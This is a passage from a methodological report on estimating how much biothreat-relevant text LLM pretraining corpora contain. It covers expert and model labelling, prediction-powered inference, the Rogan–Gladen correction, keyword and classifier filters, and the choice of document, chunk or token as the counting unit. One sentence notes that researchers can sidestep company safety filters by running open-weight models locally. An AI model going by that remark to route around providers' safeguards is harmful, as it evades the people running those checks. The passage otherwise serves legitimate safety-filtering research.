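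This is probably the nearest available measure of agreement between models and specialists, and agreement was low. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok correctly answered between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks. Performance on documents could be much better, because Wintermute and colleagues hid the hazards in attached files such as protein structures, whereas the subject of most web pages is stated openly. The results are preliminary, since the companies' filters blocked many requests before they reached the models.

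Those blocked requests would be a serious problem for a prevalence estimate. In one set-up with GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks, even though the prompt asked only for a judgement. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sampled documents are relevant, a true prevalence of 2%, and a filter blocks 15 of them along with 30 irrelevant documents. A perfect labeller would find five relevant documents among the remaining 955, or 0.5%. Counting every blocked document as relevant would give 5%. A better approach is to report the blocked documents separately and have experts read them. Researchers can avoid company filters by running an open-weight model such as Llama on their own computers, although the model itself may still refuse.

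Models may also undervalue tacit know-how, the practical knowledge people pick up by doing a job. For example, a labeller that relies on technical terms might rate an article on the chemistry of gluten above a forum post about how dough should feel when it is ready, even though an experienced baker would see the post's value. The same could happen with text about laboratory work, but no study seems to have measured it.

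### How experts go wrong

Experts disagree too, sometimes by a lot. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025) describes a survey of 18 people with experience of reviewing dual-use research and 49 synthetic biology students. They assessed four projects from iGEM, an annual competition in which student teams engineer organisms. Everyone who assessed a project received the same four to eight pages of background, read the US government's definition of dual-use research of concern and answered the same questions. Between eight and eleven experts rated each project's risk from 1 to 5, and on two projects their ratings covered four of the five points.

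The survey also asked what share of current synthetic biology research could be dual-use research of concern. The experts were all given the same definition, but their answers ranged from 3% to 100%, with an average of 46%. This suggests that experts' impressions are not a reliable way to estimate the prevalence of biothreat-relevant text.

Labels for a random sample of web pages should vary much less, because the researchers chose projects that raised enough concern to deserve a review. They also asked about risk, which requires predicting how someone might misuse the work. A written rule about what a document contains would leave less to judgement. The data come from 2021, but newer AI models wouldn't make experts agree more about the same project.

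Differences in background may explain some of the disagreement. Eleven of the 18 experts had years of laboratory experience, and ten had years of experience in broader areas such as risk analysis or the sociology of science. A virologist might recognise a dangerous detail that a risk analyst overlooks, but might also consider it routine because every virologist knows it. Students rated the projects about 0.6 points riskier on average than the experts did, so a team that saves money by using less experienced readers could get a higher estimate.

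People also get tired, and someone who has read 500 irrelevant pages may skim the next one. How often this happens in biosecurity labelling is unknown. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) reports that models identified studies that human reviewers had wrongly rejected, and recommends using a model as a second opinion. For a prevalence study, experts could recheck every document on which they and the model disagree. They should also recheck some documents on which both agree, because rechecking only the disagreements can only move the experts' labels towards the model's.

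### Correcting the model's labels with a small expert sample

Researchers can combine many cheap labels from a language model with a few better ones from experts, using a method introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Experts label a small random sample of documents that the model has also labelled, which shows how far the model's count is off. Researchers then use that error to correct the model's count for a much larger sample. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists the analysis of large text corpora among the method's uses.

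*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula for an average, which for yes-or-no labels amounts to:

estimate = λ × M + (E − λ × m)

M and m are the shares of the large and small samples, respectively, that the model marked relevant, and E is the share of the small sample that the experts marked relevant. λ (lambda) sets the weight given to the model's labels. If λ is 0, the estimate uses only the experts' labels. If λ is 1, the estimate is the model's share in the large sample plus the average difference between the experts' and the model's labels in the small sample. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased even if the model is biased.

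Suppose experts had labelled a random 1,000 of Llama's 74,865 documents, with these invented results:

| | Experts: relevant | Experts: irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: relevant | 54 | 70 | 124 |
| Llama: irrelevant | 6 | 870 | 876 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

In the small sample, the experts' share (E) is 6.0% and Llama's share (m) is 12.4%. Llama's share in the other 73,865 documents (M) is 11.4%. With λ at 1, the estimate is 11.4% + 6.0% − 12.4%, or 5.0%. This is lower than the experts' 6.0% because the small sample happened to contain a higher share of documents that Llama labelled relevant than the large one did.

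| Method | Estimated share of flagged documents | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's labels alone | 11.4% | 0.2, ignoring labelling errors |
| Experts' labels alone | 6.0% | 1.5 |
| Combined, λ = 1 | 5.0% | 1.7 |
| Combined, λ = 0.42 | 5.6% | 1.2 |

Giving Llama's labels full weight makes the estimate less precise than using the experts alone, because its many false positives add noise. With λ at 0.42, which is about the best value for these numbers, the margin falls from 1.5 to 1.2 points. Experts alone would have to read about 1,500 documents to match that. The estimate for the whole corpus would be 5.6% × 8.42%, or 0.47%, about half the estimate from Llama's labels alone.

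*PPI++* (2023) describes a way to choose λ automatically from the data and claims that the resulting estimate is essentially never worse than one from expert labels alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that it can be worse with small samples. The combined estimate is better only if the correlation between the model's labels and the experts' is high enough. For data that follow a bell curve, the correlation has to be at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of expert labels. That is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.03 for 1,000. Yes-or-no labels don't follow a bell curve, so these thresholds are only a rough guide, but the correlation in the example is about 0.6, far above both.

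Researchers can also work out in advance how many expert labels they need. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for this and warns that treating a model's predictions as expert labels leads researchers to underestimate the required sample size.

The correction adjusts the estimate to match the judgments of the experts who labelled the documents, whether or not those judgments are right. If another equally qualified panel marked 9% of the same documents relevant, the two panels would differ by more than any margin in the table. A study could have two panels label the same sample separately and publish a corrected estimate for each.

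It also helps little with documents that have no keyword hits. A stratified estimate needs a separate expert sample of these documents, and if Llama marked none of them relevant, that part of the estimate would depend entirely on the experts' labels.

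## Estimating prevalence with a trained classifier

Labeling the whole corpus with Llama would have taken too much computation, but a researcher can train a much smaller classifier on labels like Llama's and run it on every document. The classifier gives each document a score between 0 and 1, and the researcher counts the documents that score above a threshold.

Running a classifier on every document and counting the ones it flags is called "classify and count" in machine learning. This method has no sampling error because it covers the whole corpus, but it measures the share of documents flagged, which can differ from the share that is actually relevant to biothreats. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), the plan for a competition on estimating such shares, says it is well known that classify and count usually gives worse estimates than methods designed for the purpose.

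### Why the count is not the prevalence

Suppose that 0.1% of a million documents are relevant, and that a good classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%:

| | Documents | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 1,000 | 950 |
| Irrelevant | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,940 |

The flag rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true prevalence. More than nine in ten of the flagged documents are irrelevant.

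*Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) attributes the bias of classify and count to the difference between the number of false positives, which raise the count, and the number of missed documents, which lower it. In the example, the classifier wrongly flags 9,990 documents and misses 50. The errors would cancel out only if the false-positive rate were about one in 20,000.

Comparing flag rates also understates differences between corpora. In a second corpus with half the prevalence, 0.05%, the same classifier would flag 1.05% of documents. The two flag rates would differ by only about 4%, even though one corpus has twice the prevalence of the other.

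### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the researcher knows the classifier's recall and false-positive rate, some algebra removes the bias. Let f be the flag rate, r the recall, a the false-positive rate and p the prevalence. In these symbols, the earlier equation for the flag rate is:

f = r × p + a × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives:

f = a + (r − a) × p

Subtracting a from both sides and dividing by r − a gives:

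p = (f − a) / (r − a)

In the example, p = (0.01094 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.00094 / 0.94, or 0.1%, which is the true prevalence.

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It was used above to test what Llama's 11.4% could mean. Machine-learning researchers call it "adjusted count", and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) traces it back to at least 1966. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. To use the formula, a researcher has to estimate recall and the false-positive rate from documents with trusted labels.

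A medical example shows how much the estimate depends on that set. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 225 pregnant people in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test. Twelve (5.3%) tested positive. An earlier study of the test implied a recall of 94.1% and a false-positive rate of 3.1%, and correcting for these lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. But the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from near zero to almost 10%. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false-positive rate, because the earlier study included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

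With rare documents, the estimate is even more sensitive to the false-positive rate. The table keeps the flag rate at 1.094% and changes what the researcher believes about the classifier:

| Assumed recall | Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.0% | 0.100% |
| 80% | 1.0% | 0.119% |
| 95% | 0.9% | 0.206% |
| 95% | 1.1% | −0.006% |

An error of 15 percentage points in recall changes the estimate by about a fifth, while an error of 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate either doubles it or makes it negative.

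Measuring the false-positive rate precisely enough to get within 20% of the true prevalence would take about 1.1 million labelled irrelevant documents. Simple random sampling without a classifier would take 96,000 labelled documents. The correction saves labelling only if the false-positive rate is, roughly, lower than the prevalence, or if suitable labelled documents already exist.

It is much cheaper to have experts read a random sample of the documents that the classifier flagged in the corpus itself. This measures precision, and the prevalence follows from it:

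prevalence = flag rate × precision / recall

In the example, precision is 8.7%, and the experts could estimate it to within 20% by reading about 1,000 flagged documents. They would still have to estimate recall another way. If recall were 95% on a test but only 20% in the corpus, using the test figure would make the prevalence estimate nearly five times too low.

### A prevalence below zero

The EleutherAI–AISI blocklist seems an ideal case for the correction because its flag rate and test results are published. Like a classifier, a keyword screen has a recall and a false-positive rate.

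O'Brien and colleagues report a recall of 98.21% and a precision of 44.02% on their larger test collection, which had 10,809 relevant documents and 19,521 irrelevant ones. The recall means that the blocklist flagged about 10,600 of the relevant documents. For these to be 44.02% of everything it flagged, it must also have flagged about 13,500 irrelevant documents, a false-positive rate of 69%. In DCLM it flagged 8.42% of documents, so the formula gives:

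p = (0.084 − 0.692) / (0.982 − 0.692) = −2.1

That gives a prevalence of minus 210%. The smaller test collection, which left out the web documents, implies a false-positive rate of 53% and a prevalence of about minus 100%.

Sampling error can't explain results this far below zero. A flag rate is a weighted average of the recall and the false-positive rate, so it must lie between them. With those rates at 69% and 98%, no prevalence could produce a flag rate of 8.42%. Edwards and colleagues note that such impossible combinations can arise when a test's measured accuracy does not hold in the population under study.

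The cause is the unusually hard test collection, which also makes the 44% precision a poor guide to precision on the web. About a third of the collection's irrelevant documents were web pages that the blocklist had already flagged, so its false-positive rate on those pages was 100% by construction. In DCLM, its false-positive rate can't exceed 8.42% unless the blocklist performs worse than chance.

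The correction assumes that only the proportions of relevant and irrelevant documents differ between the test set and the corpus, which *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* calls prior probability shift. Within each group, the test documents have to be like those in the corpus. A beekeeping classifier tested on irrelevant pages about wasps and honey cake might wrongly flag 30% of them, but that rate would be useless for correcting its count in a corpus whose irrelevant pages are about tax law and football.

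A result of minus 210% is obviously wrong, but smaller mismatches are more dangerous because the result can look plausible. Llama's labels imply that the blocklist's false-positive rate in DCLM is about 7.5%, which gives a prevalence of about 1%. (This is not independent evidence for the earlier estimate of 0.96%, because both come from the same labels.) If a test had put the false-positive rate at 8%, the estimate would have been 0.47%, and the researcher could not have told from that result that it was about half what it should be.

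*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that borrowed error rates cause a bias that grows in proportion to 1/J, where J is the recall minus the false-positive rate. The blocklist's J is 0.29 on the larger test, which multiplies the effect of a mismatch by about 3.4. The paper's examples are language models that grade other models' answers. On biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's, so its error rates depended on whose answers it was grading. In the worse of the two subjects studied, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the weaker model was better.

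The same thing could happen to a researcher who measures a classifier's error rates on one corpus and uses them to compare two corpora. In one of Fiedler's simulations, the shared correction did worse than no correction once the mismatch was large enough.

Replacing a negative result with zero would hide the problem. Bayesian methods, which start from a range of plausible values for each unknown, never give a negative prevalence, but they could also hide the problem by returning a value close to zero. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* points out that the Rogan–Gladen approach requires unbiased estimates of the test's accuracy for the specific application. Getting these estimates for a web corpus means labelling documents from that corpus.

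### Using the scores instead of a single count

Counting documents above a threshold throws away information, because a score of 0.51 counts the same as a score of 0.99. An alternative is to add up the scores. The sum estimates the number of relevant documents if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the documents with a score of 0.1 are relevant, about 20% of those with a score of 0.2, and so on. A thousand documents with a score of 0.02 would then add 20 to the estimate, although none of them would pass a threshold of 0.5.

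Calibration is hard to maintain when relevant documents are rare. A classifier's scores reflect the mix of documents it was trained on, and 34% of the training documents in the EleutherAI–AISI study were relevant. If a score of 0.5 meant a 50% chance of relevance in that mix, it would mean only about a 2% chance in a corpus where 1% of documents are relevant. Small errors also add up in a large corpus, and scores that were too high by 0.001 would add 410,000 documents to a count for DCLM.

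*Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) tested this by shifting a classifier's scores up or down by a fixed amount on a logarithmic scale. As the shift grew, several estimation methods became less accurate and their margins of error became less reliable. Half of the documents used to set up the methods were positive, so the tests provide little evidence about a target as rare as one in 1,000.

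Other methods keep the Rogan–Gladen formula but move the threshold to make the corrected estimate more stable. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) describes several, including median sweep, which calculates the estimate at many thresholds and takes the median.

For a rare target, a high threshold is often best. Suppose raising the threshold in the first example cuts recall from 95% to 50% but cuts the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01%. The classifier now flags 0.06% of documents, and the correction again gives 0.1%. If the researcher mistakenly believes the false-positive rate is 0.02%, twice its true value, the estimate falls only to 0.08%.

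This classifier would make a poor filter because it misses half of the relevant documents. Developers removing dangerous text will usually accept many false positives to avoid missing anything, so the threshold that suits a filter is bad for measuring prevalence.

### The ModernBERT classifier

O'Brien and colleagues built their classifier from ModernBERT-Large, an existing model for reading text, by training it further on 198,184 labelled documents:

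| Training documents | Relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Original texts from the WMDP collections | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Texts rewritten by a language model | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| DCLM web pages labelled by Llama | 6,485 | 53,051 |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 |

Fewer than one in ten of the relevant examples came from the web, so the classifier had few examples from which to learn what relevant text looks like on an ordinary website.

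They also tried two older models, BERT and SciBERT, but ModernBERT did better. They think this is probably because it can read up to 8,192 tokens at once. They split longer documents into chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold.

The classifier scored only the documents that the blocklist flagged, so it could remove at most 8.42% of the pretraining documents at any threshold, and every relevant document without enough keyword hits stayed in the corpus. Running the classifier on the other 91.58% might not have helped much, because all of the web examples it was trained on had keyword hits.

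#### Two thresholds

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flagged 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents. These were about 11% of the blocklist's hits in the pretraining data and 22% in the annealing data. A larger share of the annealing hits may really have been relevant, since over a third of the annealing documents were scientific papers and abstracts. But the classifier may also wrongly flag papers more often than web pages, and the two percentages don't distinguish between these explanations.

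For their main filter, O'Brien and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the annealing data. If the scores were calibrated, this would mean removing every document with more than about a 1% chance of being relevant. That is reasonable for a filter meant to miss as little as possible, but as a measurement, the 5% mostly reflects the choice of threshold. The same classifier flags either 2.02% or 4.96% of the same documents, depending on the threshold.

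*DETER* explicitly chose how much text to remove instead of setting a threshold in advance. The study removed the highest-scoring documents until they made up 20% of the tokens in the corpus, so the 20% is not an estimate of how much medical text the corpus contained.

The models trained on the filtered data provide indirect evidence of what the higher threshold missed. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, a web page that accompanies the released models, gives each model's average score on two versions of the WMDP-Bio test. A model that guessed would score about 25%.

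| Filter used throughout training | Annealing documents removed | Average WMDP-Bio score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39.66% |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | 2.02% | 33.70% |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.0105 | 4.96% | 30.50% |
| Blocklist only | 9.36% | 29.90% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.0105 reduced the score by another 3.2 points. This suggests that the model learned relevant material from some of the documents the classifier scored between the two thresholds, and that the 0.94% flagged at 0.5 missed some relevant text. The evidence is not strong, because each row describes a single model and each test has only about 1,000 questions, so chance could move a score by a point or more. The difference of 0.6 points between the last two rows is too small to interpret.

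The flagged 0.94% also includes false positives, and there is no way to tell whether they outnumber the missed documents. O'Brien and colleagues published precision and recall for the blocklist but do not appear to have done so for the classifier. Even if they had, a correction based on test results from the same collection would probably have been wrong, as it was for the blocklist.

#### What the classifier wrongly removed

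O'Brien and colleagues printed 12 removed documents, all from the annealing data, which was filtered at the 0.0105 threshold. At least four are unrelated to dangerous biology.

Two of these are the news story about oil prices and the encyclopaedia article on a college basketball tournament, both mentioned earlier. The oil story refers to COVID-19 infections and lockdowns but is mostly about the price of a barrel and the production plans of oil-exporting countries. The basketball article explains how the organisers seeded the teams, and its only connection to disease is a sentence saying the pandemic forced them to cancel the event after the first day.

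The third is the programmer's question about protecting .NET software, which doesn't mention disease. The last is a set of sentences to translate into French, including one about monitoring droughts. O'Brien and colleagues trained the classifier only on English text, and they suggest that translation exercises may have confused it as a result.

Most of the other eight documents are about ordinary medicine or biology. They include a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, a summary of research on lung transplant rejection and a short article explaining that doctors sometimes prescribe two antibiotics together. Whether these count as false positives depends on the redacted criteria, but it is hard to see how the antibiotics article would help anyone build a weapon.

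Only four of the 12 documents are scientific papers or web pages, the two sources that account for the vast majority of removals, so the 12 do not show that a third of all removed documents were unrelated to biology. Of those four, only the oil story is clearly off topic, but four documents are too few to estimate precision. The 12 may also make the classifier look worse than it would at the higher threshold of 0.5, since it is unclear how many of them would have scored above it.

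### Anthropic's classifiers

Chen and colleagues compared several kinds of classifier before choosing one. They count six methods, which they list under five headings, two of them with more than one version:

| Method | How it scores a document | What it runs on |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned constitutional | A model trained on labelled harmful and harmless text | A model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku |
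| Prompted constitutional (two versions) | A model instructed to flag text that breaks written rules | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Holdout loss (two versions) | Compares how well two models predict the text | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| FastText | Looks for words and pairs of words typical of harmful text | A very simple model, orders of magnitude cheaper than the small one |
| Named entities | Measures how densely listed names appear | A string search, the cheapest method |

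Holdout loss is the least obvious of these. A language model predicts each word from the words before it, and does so better for kinds of text it has been given before. If one model has been given sailing manuals and an otherwise identical model has not, the first will be better at predicting a page about knots but no better at predicting a cake recipe. The size of this advantage can therefore be used to score how closely a page resembles a sailing manual. Chen and colleagues made their specialised model in two ways, by training it on harmful documents and by putting harmful documents in its prompt.

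#### The synthetic test

Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on synthetic documents written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For harmless documents, the model answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. For harmful ones, a version of the model without the usual refusals answered the WMDP questions.

They measured performance by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

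F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect classifier. The prompted classifier scored highest, at 0.96, and the fine-tuned one came second, at 0.94.

These F1 scores aren't enough to correct a count of flagged documents, because the correction requires the recall and the false-positive rate separately, and different combinations of precision and recall can give the same F1. F1 also depends on the share of documents that are harmful. Suppose that half of the test documents were harmful and that the fine-tuned classifier's precision and recall were both 94%. Its false-positive rate would then be 6%. With the same recall and false-positive rate in a corpus where 0.1% of documents are harmful, it would flag 6.1% of the corpus, its precision would be 1.5%, and its F1 would fall from 0.94 to 0.03.

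The classifier's real performance was probably not that bad, because most web pages are easier to recognise as harmless than answers to chemistry questions are. But harmful web pages may be harder to recognise than the synthetic harmful documents used in the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all of those as answers to exam-style questions, while real documents might be badly scanned papers or forum threads that cover several subjects. The same model also powered the prompted classifier, which may have given that classifier an advantage.

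#### The best classifier on the test was the worse filter

Because the prompted classifier took so much compute to run, Chen and colleagues used it only to recheck text the fine-tuned classifier had flagged. Adding this second step made the filter worse. A model trained on the data filtered in two steps scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. The increase may be noise, but a useful filter should have clearly lowered the score.

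Chen and colleagues suspect a mismatch between synthetic and real documents, known as distribution shift. They also suggest that harm may be too subtle to describe well in a prompt, and that learning from labelled examples gave the fine-tuned classifier an advantage. The prompted classifier may also have cleared many harmful documents when it rechecked them, which would mean that its recall was much lower on real text than on the test. Reading a few hundred of the documents it cleared would help settle this.

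This is a reason not to choose a classifier for estimating prevalence by its score on artificial documents. Chen and colleagues found the problem only because they trained models on the filtered data, which would be too expensive for most people who want to measure a corpus. Even with this check, modest differences between filters would be hard to detect, because the unfiltered model scored 33.7% on the hazardous questions, less than nine points above guessing, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points.

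#### The 0.939 threshold

Chen and colleagues chose the fine-tuned classifier alone and report their main result at a threshold of 0.939. They compared thresholds by how much each one lowered the trained model's score on hazardous questions and whether it also lowered scores on harmless subjects. They did not choose the threshold to make the number of flagged documents match the number of harmful ones.

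Their threshold is about 90 times the 0.0105 in the EleutherAI–AISI study, but this doesn't mean that their filter removed less. The two classifiers were trained on different examples to detect different things, so their scores aren't comparable. A threshold of 0.939 would remove most of the corpus if a classifier gave most web pages a score of 0.95, but almost nothing if its scores rarely went above 0.5.

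## Counting documents, passages or tokens

A classifier can score documents, passages or tokens, and the prevalence of biothreat-relevant text in a corpus depends on which unit is counted. A document is one item in the corpus. A passage is a continuous stretch of a document, such as a paragraph or a fixed-length chunk. A token is a word or part of a word.

Suppose a book of 77,000 tokens contains one relevant passage of 200 tokens. A count of documents treats the whole book as relevant, although the passage makes up only about 0.3% of its tokens. Now add 23 harmless web pages of 1,000 tokens each to make a small invented corpus, and divide all of it into chunks of 1,000 tokens:

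| Unit | Relevant | Total | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1 | 24 | 4.2% |
| Chunks | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Tokens | 200 | 100,000 | 0.2% |

All three figures are correct, and the largest is about 20 times the smallest. The chunk figure depends on chunk size. With 100-token chunks, the passage would overlap two or three of the 1,000 chunks, giving a prevalence of 0.2% or 0.3%. The document figure depends on how much relevant text a document must contain to count as relevant. Here one passage is enough, but if the rule required half of the text to be relevant, document prevalence would be zero.

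### How one chunk flags a whole document

The EleutherAI–AISI classifier scores chunks of up to 8,192 tokens, but O'Brien and colleagues flag a whole document if any one chunk scores high. This makes sense for a filter, because one dangerous passage in a long report could matter, but it also makes long documents more likely to be flagged by mistake.

Let q be the chance that the classifier wrongly flags a harmless chunk. The chance that it correctly passes the chunk is 1 − q. If a document has k harmless chunks and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − q)ᵏ. The chance of at least one mistake, which is enough to flag the document, is therefore:

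chance of a wrongly flagged document = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, it has a 9.6% chance of flagging a harmless document of ten chunks and a 63% chance of flagging one of 100 chunks. *Moby-Dick* without its chapter headings is about 283,000 tokens long, or 35 chunks, so the classifier would have a 30% chance of flagging it.

Errors in the same document are probably not independent, because its chunks usually share a subject and an author. A classifier that wrongly flags one chapter of a veterinary textbook will probably flag others too, while it may pass every chapter of a novel about sailing. When errors cluster, fewer documents contain at least one than if the errors were independent. In the extreme case, where the classifier gets either every chunk of a document wrong or none, the chance that a document contains an error stays at 1% however long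 it is. The real chance for a long document is probably between 1% and the result of the formula.

The same rule also raises recall for long documents that contain several relevant chunks, since the classifier only has to flag one of them. A classifier that processes only the opening of each document, like Huang and colleagues', can miss a relevant passage near the end.

Keyword rules that don't divide hits by length, such as the EleutherAI–AISI blocklist, also favour long documents. Suppose that harmless text contains one stray blocklist term per 10,000 tokens on average, scattered at random. If a document is long enough to expect m stray hits, its chance of containing two or more is:

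1 − e⁻ᵐ × (1 + m)

For short documents, the chance of reaching two hits grows with roughly the square of the length, so a 1,200-token page is almost four times as likely to reach two hits as a 600-token page.

### How long the documents are

The size of these effects depends on how long the documents in a corpus are. Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, measured document lengths in 13 public corpora as part of a study of headings and other formatting. The table combines some of the medians with the two formulas, again assuming a 1% error rate per chunk and one stray term per 10,000 tokens:

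| Collection | Median length in tokens | Chunks of up to 8,192 tokens | Chance of a wrongly flagged chunk | Chance of two or more stray terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 244 | 1 | 1% | 0.03% |
| DCLM (web pages) | 614 | 1 | 1% | 0.2% |
| FinePDFs (PDF files) | 1,230 | 1 | 1% | 0.7% |
| YouTube transcripts | 1,779 | 1 | 1% | 1.4% |
| Dolma 3 (scanned and converted PDF files) | 5,056 | 1 | 1% | 9% |
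| UK parliamentary debates | 45,251 | 6 | 5.9% | 94% |
| Dolma (books) | 77,297 | 10 | 9.6% | 99.6% |
| Books published before 1929 | 135,399 | 17 | 16% | over 99.9% |

Under these assumptions, a keyword rule that works tolerably on web pages would flag nearly every book. Splitting documents into chunks causes less bias because the chunks are large. A classifier that could read only 512 tokens at a time, however, would split the typical Dolma book into 151 chunks and have a 78% chance of wrongly flagging it.

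The lengths are approximate. Freeburg is a single independent researcher, and the original run for ten of the corpora did not record how they were sampled. A repeat measurement of the Dolma 3 files gave a median about half the figure in the table. For the parliamentary debates, reading from the start of a file instead of sampling at random reduced the median by a factor of almost eight. Even with errors this large, books and debates would still be far longer than web pages.

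DCLM has few documents long enough for the any-chunk rule to matter. When Freeburg measured it again, a sample of 6,839 documents contained only 138 full stretches of 8,192 tokens, so at most 2% of the documents were long enough to fill one chunk, let alone need another. Those few documents still held at least 14% of the sampled tokens. The blocklist's bias probably matters more for DCLM, because it also makes a page of ordinary length more likely to be flagged than a short one. The 8.42% of documents it flagged are probably longer than average, in which case they contain more than 8.42% of the tokens.

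Researchers can deal with the length bias by reporting the share of chunks flagged, which doesn't rise just because some documents are long. They can also estimate error rates separately for short and long documents, since a false-positive rate measured on web pages won't hold for books. If they need a label for each document, they can raise the threshold for long ones. Keeping the false-positive rate at 1% for a ten-chunk document would require a rate of about 0.1% per chunk, and the stricter threshold would miss more relevant text.

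### Documents and tokens in the annealing data

Choosing a unit also decides how much weight each kind of source gets. The table shows the main sources in the annealing data that O'Brien and colleagues used, with averages calculated from their document and token counts:

| Source | Share of documents | Share of tokens | Average tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 23% | 50% | 1,220 |
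| Scientific papers and abstracts | 35% | 23% | 370 |
| Instruction exercises | 32% | 17% | 290 |
| Wikipedia | 7% | 7% | 600 |
| Stack Exchange | 3% | 3% | 570 |

Scientific papers contribute the most documents, but web pages contribute the most tokens. Most of the scientific entries are probably abstracts, because they are short and full papers usually run to thousands of tokens.

Suppose 10% of the scientific documents and 1% of the web pages are relevant, nothing else is, and the relevant documents are of average length for their source. Then 3.7% of documents are relevant, and they contain 2.8% of the tokens. If instead 1% of the scientific documents and 10% of the web pages are relevant, 2.7% of documents are relevant, and they contain 5.2% of the tokens. Changing the unit can therefore raise or lower a figure, or reverse a comparison between two corpora.

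The share of tokens that O'Brien and colleagues removed is similarly uncertain. Their main filter removed 4.96% of the annealing documents, about 4.4 million. These contained 3.2% of the tokens if they were as long as the average scientific document, or 10.8% if they were as long as the average web page. The true share is probably between these figures because most of the removed documents came from these two sources, but the filter may have picked out unusually long documents from each.

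### Labelling individual tokens

Rathi and Radford filtered single tokens instead of whole documents. They wanted to remove medical knowledge while keeping related knowledge, such as general biology. They chose medicine rather than biothreats because their models were too small to show any dangerous abilities.

A person could label tokens by hand, but training a classifier takes millions of labels. They therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features. Each feature tends to become active when the model reads about a particular theme. The labelling had four steps:

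1. A language model wrote a short description of each feature of an existing autoencoder, built for Google's Gemma 2 9B.
2. Another language model decided which descriptions were medical. After discarding features whose descriptions fitted badly, Rathi and Radford had about 600 left.
3. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it, meaning four standard deviations above their average.
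4. They then added neighbouring tokens on which at least one medical feature was active, and repeated this until there were no more to add.

The last step is meant to label whole phrases, such as all three words of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". The method still makes mistakes, and Rathi and Radford describe the labels as noisy.

Labeling a whole corpus this way would have taken too much computing, so the researchers trained a small classifier to imitate the labels, a process called distillation. The training data was 8.2 million tokens from academic papers and web pages, half of them medical. The classifier combines two small language models, one that processes text from left to right and one from right to left, so it can use the words on both sides of an ambiguous word such as "virus" to tell whether the text is about disease or computers.

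This classifier had an F1 of 0.894 on tokens from educational web pages. A separate classifier for whole documents, trained on labels from Claude Sonnet 4, had an F1 of 0.941. The two tests used different units and labels, so the scores don't show which classifier would give a better estimate or make a better filter.

#### How much text each unit marks

Rathi and Radford applied both classifiers to FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. The results show how much the definition of a medical document matters:

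| Rule for calling a document medical | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| The token classifier marks at least one token | about 77% |
| The token classifier marks more than 10% of tokens | 37% |
| The document classifier flags it | 18% |

The 77% figure is a poor measure of prevalence because it counts every document with at least one marked token, so one error is enough to count a harmless document. The token classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on about 11% of tokens. Even if it wrongly marked only one in 1,000 harmless tokens, with independent errors, it would mark at least one token in 63% of harmless 1,000-token documents.

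The document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but the autoencoder method labelled only half of the tokens in those documents as medical. If the flagged documents are of average length, removing them cuts 18% of the corpus, while the medical tokens in them make up only 9% of it. Document filtering also leaves behind the medical tokens in the other documents, so medical tokens make up more than 9% of the corpus in total. The flags aren't necessarily wrong, though, since an article about a hospital can be medical even if many of its sentences are about the building.

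For several experiments, Rathi and Radford chose in advance what share of tokens to remove. They removed exactly 20% when comparing different token classifiers, and between 3% and 50% when comparing token filtering with document filtering. Like the 20% in *DETER*, these percentages are experimental settings and don't estimate prevalence.

#### How the two kinds of filtering compare

In the comparison that removed between 3% and 50% of tokens, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters and measured how well each predicted medical and biological text. For the same drop in performance on medical text, token filtering harmed performance on biological text less than document filtering did.

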